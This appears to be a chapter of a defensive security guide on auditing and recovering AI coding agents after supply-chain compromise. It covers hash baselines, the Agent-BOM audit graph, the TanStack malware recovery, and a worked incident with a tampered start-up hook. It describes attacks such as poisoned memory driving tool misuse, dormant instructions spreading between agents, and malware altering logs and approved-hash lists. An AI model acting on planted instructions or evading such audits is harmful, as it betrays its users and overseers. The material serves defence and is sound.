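A baseline is a list of hashes recorded while a machine is in a known good state. It works like the start-up check on settings and hooks, but it also covers the harness, the instruction files and the extensions. It has to reveal new files too, because Mini Shai-Hulud could add a settings file to a project that had none, and a check that only recomputed the known hashes would have missed it. The maintainers therefore list everything in the folders from which the harness, the editor or the operating system starts programs.

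Malware on the agent's machine may alter the baseline, so a second copy should be kept on another machine, which compares it with a snapshot of the agent's disk. The date of each comparison should also be recorded. If the files matched on Monday night but not on Tuesday night, investigators can start with the 24 hours in between.

Hashes show that a file changed, but other records have to show how it changed and what happened next.

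| Record | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Which files changed, and between which two checks | Who changed them, and code that ran only in memory |
| Process log | Which program started which other program, and when | What a program did internally |
| Network log | Which program contacted which address, and how much it sent | The contents of encrypted traffic |
| The provider's log of credential use | When and from where someone used a credential | A copy that nobody has used yet |
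| Tool-call log | What the model had read before each request | Programs that start without a tool call |

The machine should send these logs immediately to an external store where the agent's account can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Snyk found that Mini Shai-Hulud could add a workflow that collected a repository's secrets and then deleted the record of its own run. The malware also encrypted what it stole, so victims could not have identified the stolen secrets even from a complete recording of the network traffic.

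To link tool calls to inputs, the harness gives every item that enters the model's context an identifier and records its source and hash. The record of each tool call lists the items in the context at the time. An investigator can start with text from outsiders that arrived shortly before a suspicious call. However, the record shows only what the model had read, and a planted sentence may have been in the context for an hour before the model acted on it.

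Such logs contain prompts and command output, which may include passwords and private code. The harness should remove known secrets before sending an entry, and few people should be able to read the store.

### Tracing an attack with Agent-BOM

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines records of this kind into a graph called Agent-BOM, named after the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. Such a list can show that an agent has a tool for deleting files, but not why the agent used it on a particular day.

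For an agent system S, the graph is B_S = (A, V, E, α). A is the set of agents. The nodes in V represent either lasting parts of the system (models, prompts, tools, skills, code and long-term memory) or elements of a run (inputs, goals, context, reasoning, decisions, actions and results). E contains directed connections between nodes, such as from a decision to the tool it selected or from an action to the memory it changed. The function α attaches security information to nodes and connections, including where a text came from, whether a component passed its integrity check and whether the user confirmed an action.

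An audit rule consists of a starting point, a backward trace, a forward trace and a set of conditions. In the rule for tool misuse, the investigator starts at a tool call, traces back to the decision to use the tool and the text behind that decision, then traces forward to the result. The call counts as misuse if the tool received dangerous arguments, untrusted text influenced the call, and the effects went beyond the user's task. An agent that deletes a folder because its user asked does not meet these conditions.

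Li and colleagues wrote a rule for each of the ten entries in OWASP's list and built a plugin that creates the graph while OpenClaw runs. They evaluated it on four staged attacks, which together covered all ten entries:

- poisoned memory that led to tool misuse in a later session
- a hijacked extension that led to unexpected code execution
- an attack that spread between several agents
- an abuse of privileges that exploited misplaced trust.

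The graph reportedly reconstructed the attack chains accurately. The four chosen attacks show that the method can represent such chains, but they are far too few to estimate how many attacks it would miss or how often it would flag ordinary work.

The method also assumes that nobody can tamper with how the logs are collected or stored. Malware running as the user may well break that assumption if the plugin runs under the same account. Even if the logs are intact, a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its decision.

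Mini Shai-Hulud's hook would have bypassed the reasoning and decision nodes. Investigators could still find it by comparing the tool calls with the process log. If the harness started a program that matches neither a tool call nor an approved hook, something has probably changed the configuration.

### Recovery in order

Victims of the TanStack attack received conflicting advice about what to do first. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), which reproduces the official advisory, recommended replacing all exposed credentials immediately. Kurmi warned victims to isolate the computer and copy its disk before revoking npm tokens. The malware could create a token with a description saying that revoking it would wipe the owner's computer, and Kurmi reports that the malware contained a routine to carry out the wipe.

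The following order allows for that threat.

1. Isolate the machine. Disconnecting it stops further theft and prevents the malware from publishing more packages from there. It also makes it harder for a token monitor to learn that a token no longer works. The team should suspend release jobs at the same time, as a poisoned build could otherwise go out during the investigation. A cloud machine needs its traffic blocked, since deleting it would destroy the evidence.

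2. Preserve the evidence. The team copies the disk, and the memory if possible, and downloads logs that the hosting site or registry will soon delete. Snyk recommends removing the background programs before revoking tokens, which reduces the danger of a wipe but also destroys evidence. A disk copy avoids that loss. If nobody can make one quickly, Snyk's order is a reasonable fallback, because the stolen credentials remain usable during any delay. On a disposable runner, where a wipe would destroy little of value, the team can take a snapshot and revoke the credentials within minutes.

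3. Revoke the credentials from a clean device, and test that the old ones fail. The list should include everything that a process on the machine could have read, whether or not anyone has misused it. Cline's surviving npm token shows why the test matters. New credentials must not go onto the old machine, where the malware could steal them again.

4. Rebuild the agent and everything it loads at start-up. The team starts with a new disk image, installs the harness from a verified release, and restores settings from a reviewed version that predates the attack. Copying the old home folder would bring back any hooks and background services in it. If the source of the infection was a package, the team also installs an unaffected version with installation scripts turned off.

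5. Compare released files with their source. A package may contain malicious code even if the repository is clean, so the team rebuilds each version published since the last clean check and compares the results. If the builds are not reproducible, a person has to examine the differences.

6. Notify users. If the team already knows that a release is malicious, it should send the first warning at once and add details later. OSV's TanStack advisory is a good model because it gives the exact versions, the six minutes in which they appeared, the credentials to replace, and a way to inspect a package without running it.

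A single missed credential can let an attacker in even after a company has replaced the others. According to *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), by the monitoring software company Grafana Labs, the malware ran on the company's runners on 11 May, and the company replaced the credentials it believed were affected. On 14 May, an attacker used one it had missed and began copying all of its repositories. The company learned of a ransom demand on 16 May and refused to pay.

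The second response was much broader. Grafana Labs suspended every GitHub application it used within about three and a half hours of confirming the compromise. It then froze all non-critical code changes for eight days and reopened each repository only after a full review. This approach is disruptive, but it does not depend on correctly guessing which credentials the attacker has. Grafana Labs also scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and hired the security firm Mandiant to check its conclusions, and Mandiant found no evidence of altered code in the repositories that supply users.

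In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI reports that the malware reached two employees' devices and stole some credentials from repositories those employees could access. The exposed secrets included the certificates that identify OpenAI's applications as genuine. Revoking the old certificate immediately might have stopped Macs from opening newly downloaded copies of genuine OpenAI applications. OpenAI instead blocked Apple's approval of new software under that certificate, checked what had already been approved, and gave Mac users until 12 June to update the desktop applications and the Codex command-line tool.

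OpenAI was still rolling out a setting that would have blocked such a recent package, so neither employee's device had the setting yet. A team that rebuilds its machines should therefore fix the original weakness before reconnecting them.

### Backups and other agents can bring the attack back

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines a hypothetical attack in which a dormant instruction spreads through many agents before a later message activates it. Recovery has to cover every place where an agent keeps lasting state, because replacing the model would not remove a malicious skill, and an instruction already stored in memory would remain after the message was deleted. Restoring from a backup made after the instruction arrived would bring the instruction back, and an agent that can write to its own backups can damage them.

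Memory is the hardest part to restore because a planted note may look useful. The team can restore a copy from before the attack, or start with an empty memory and add back only notes that someone has read. Starting empty is safer, but the agent loses what it learned about the project.

Agents can also reinfect each other. Using invented inputs, Matsuoka calculates an example with two kinds of agents. An infected agent passes the instruction to fewer than one other agent of its own kind on average, so either kind alone would eventually be free of it. But because each kind also infects the other, total infections grow by a factor of 1.092 per round and double in about eight rounds. Isolating the agents and limiting what they store reduces the factor to 0.381, which would leave about 6% of the infections after three rounds. Matsuoka found no public case of the complete attack, but the example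 is still a good reason to isolate all connected agents before rebuilding any of them.

### Fixes that nobody announces

A compromise may also begin with a flaw that the vendor has already repaired. On 19 October 2026, Pillar Security disclosed a flaw in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Poireault (2026), in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*, reports that it affected versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32 on Windows and Windows Subsystem for Linux. A remote tool server could run a command by hiding it in its login address, because OpenCode opened the address through PowerShell, a practice that the Model Context Protocol's guidance forbids.

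Pillar Security reported the flaw privately at the end of August. About a month later, OpenCode's developer, Anomaly, acknowledged the report but replied that malicious tool servers were "outside their threat model". Anomaly fixed the flaw in version 1.18.33 on 28 September without requesting a CVE number or publishing an advisory.

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers take a similar position on local tool servers. That position is much weaker for remote servers, because a user who connects to one has agreed to exchange data with it, not to run its code. Still, Pillar Security's proposed severity of 9.8 out of 10 seems high, since the victim must first connect to a server that the attacker controls.

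Delaying publication can protect users while no fix exists. Once an open-source project has released the fix, attackers can find it in the public code, so further silence mainly hurts users. Users with automatic updates may have received version 1.18.33 without knowing that it mattered, but anyone who had pinned an older version had no particular reason to change it until Pillar Security published its report three weeks later. Scanners that rely on CVE records could not warn them either.

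Pinning is still worthwhile, but pinned components need regular review. The example project's maintainers review each one at least once a month, even if no advisory has appeared. They read the code changes as well as the release notes, looking for changes to how the program starts commands, checks addresses or handles credentials. They also examine updated dependencies. In OpenCode's case, Pillar Security considered the new check on login addresses insufficient, and the decisive repair was an update to the component that opened those addresses.

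When the maintainers fix a flaw in their own tool server, they publish the affected versions, its effect and the fixed version on the day of the release, and request a CVE number. They do this even if they think an attack is unlikely, because users who run the software differently may face a greater risk.

### A changed hook on the review agent's machine

Suppose a nightly comparison finds an unfamiliar start-up hook in the disk image for the example project's review machines. The image matched its baseline the night before. The start-up check inside the image raised no alarm because whoever added the hook also added its hash to the approved list. Deleting each machine after its review did not remove the hook, since every new machine started from the same altered image.

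The maintainers stop the workflow, block traffic from any review machine still running, and save copies of the image and the logs. They then list what they must assume was exposed.

| Presumed exposed | Reason | Evidence that would narrow the list |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider's key | The hook ran outside the sandbox and may have read the key from the proxy's memory | The proxy ran on a separate machine, and its log shows only normal requests |
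| The token that posts reviews | The posting job uses the same image | The hook and the approved list are the only differences, and the posting job never starts the harness |
| The day's reviews and merged changes | The hook could have altered what the model read or wrote | A maintainer rereads each merged change and finds nothing wrong |
| The credential for uploading disk images | Somebody may have used it to replace the image | The image store's log shows that the change came by another route |
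| The laptops that hold this credential | The attacker may have stolen it there | The laptops match their baselines, and their logs show no unexpected programs |
| Packages published that night | The release runners may use the same image | The release runners use a different, unchanged image, and a clean rebuild matches the packages |

Evidence can also make the list longer. If the image store's log shows an upload from one maintainer's account while she was asleep, her laptop becomes the likely source. The maintainers have to add her hosting site login, her npm account and every other project on that laptop to the list.

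Investigators can use a log to rule out the compromise of an item only if the log would have recorded the attack. If the network log covers only commands run inside the sandbox, they can't use an empty log to rule out network activity by the hook. Someone may still have copied the key even if the model provider's records show no strange requests.

The maintainers replace all the listed credentials before the investigation finishes, because replacing them takes perhaps an hour. They use the evidence mainly to decide on the slower work, such as which laptops to rebuild and how many merged changes to read again. They build the new image from reviewed source on a clean machine, with a new upload credential. Before restarting the review agent, they compare the image with the baseline kept elsewhere.
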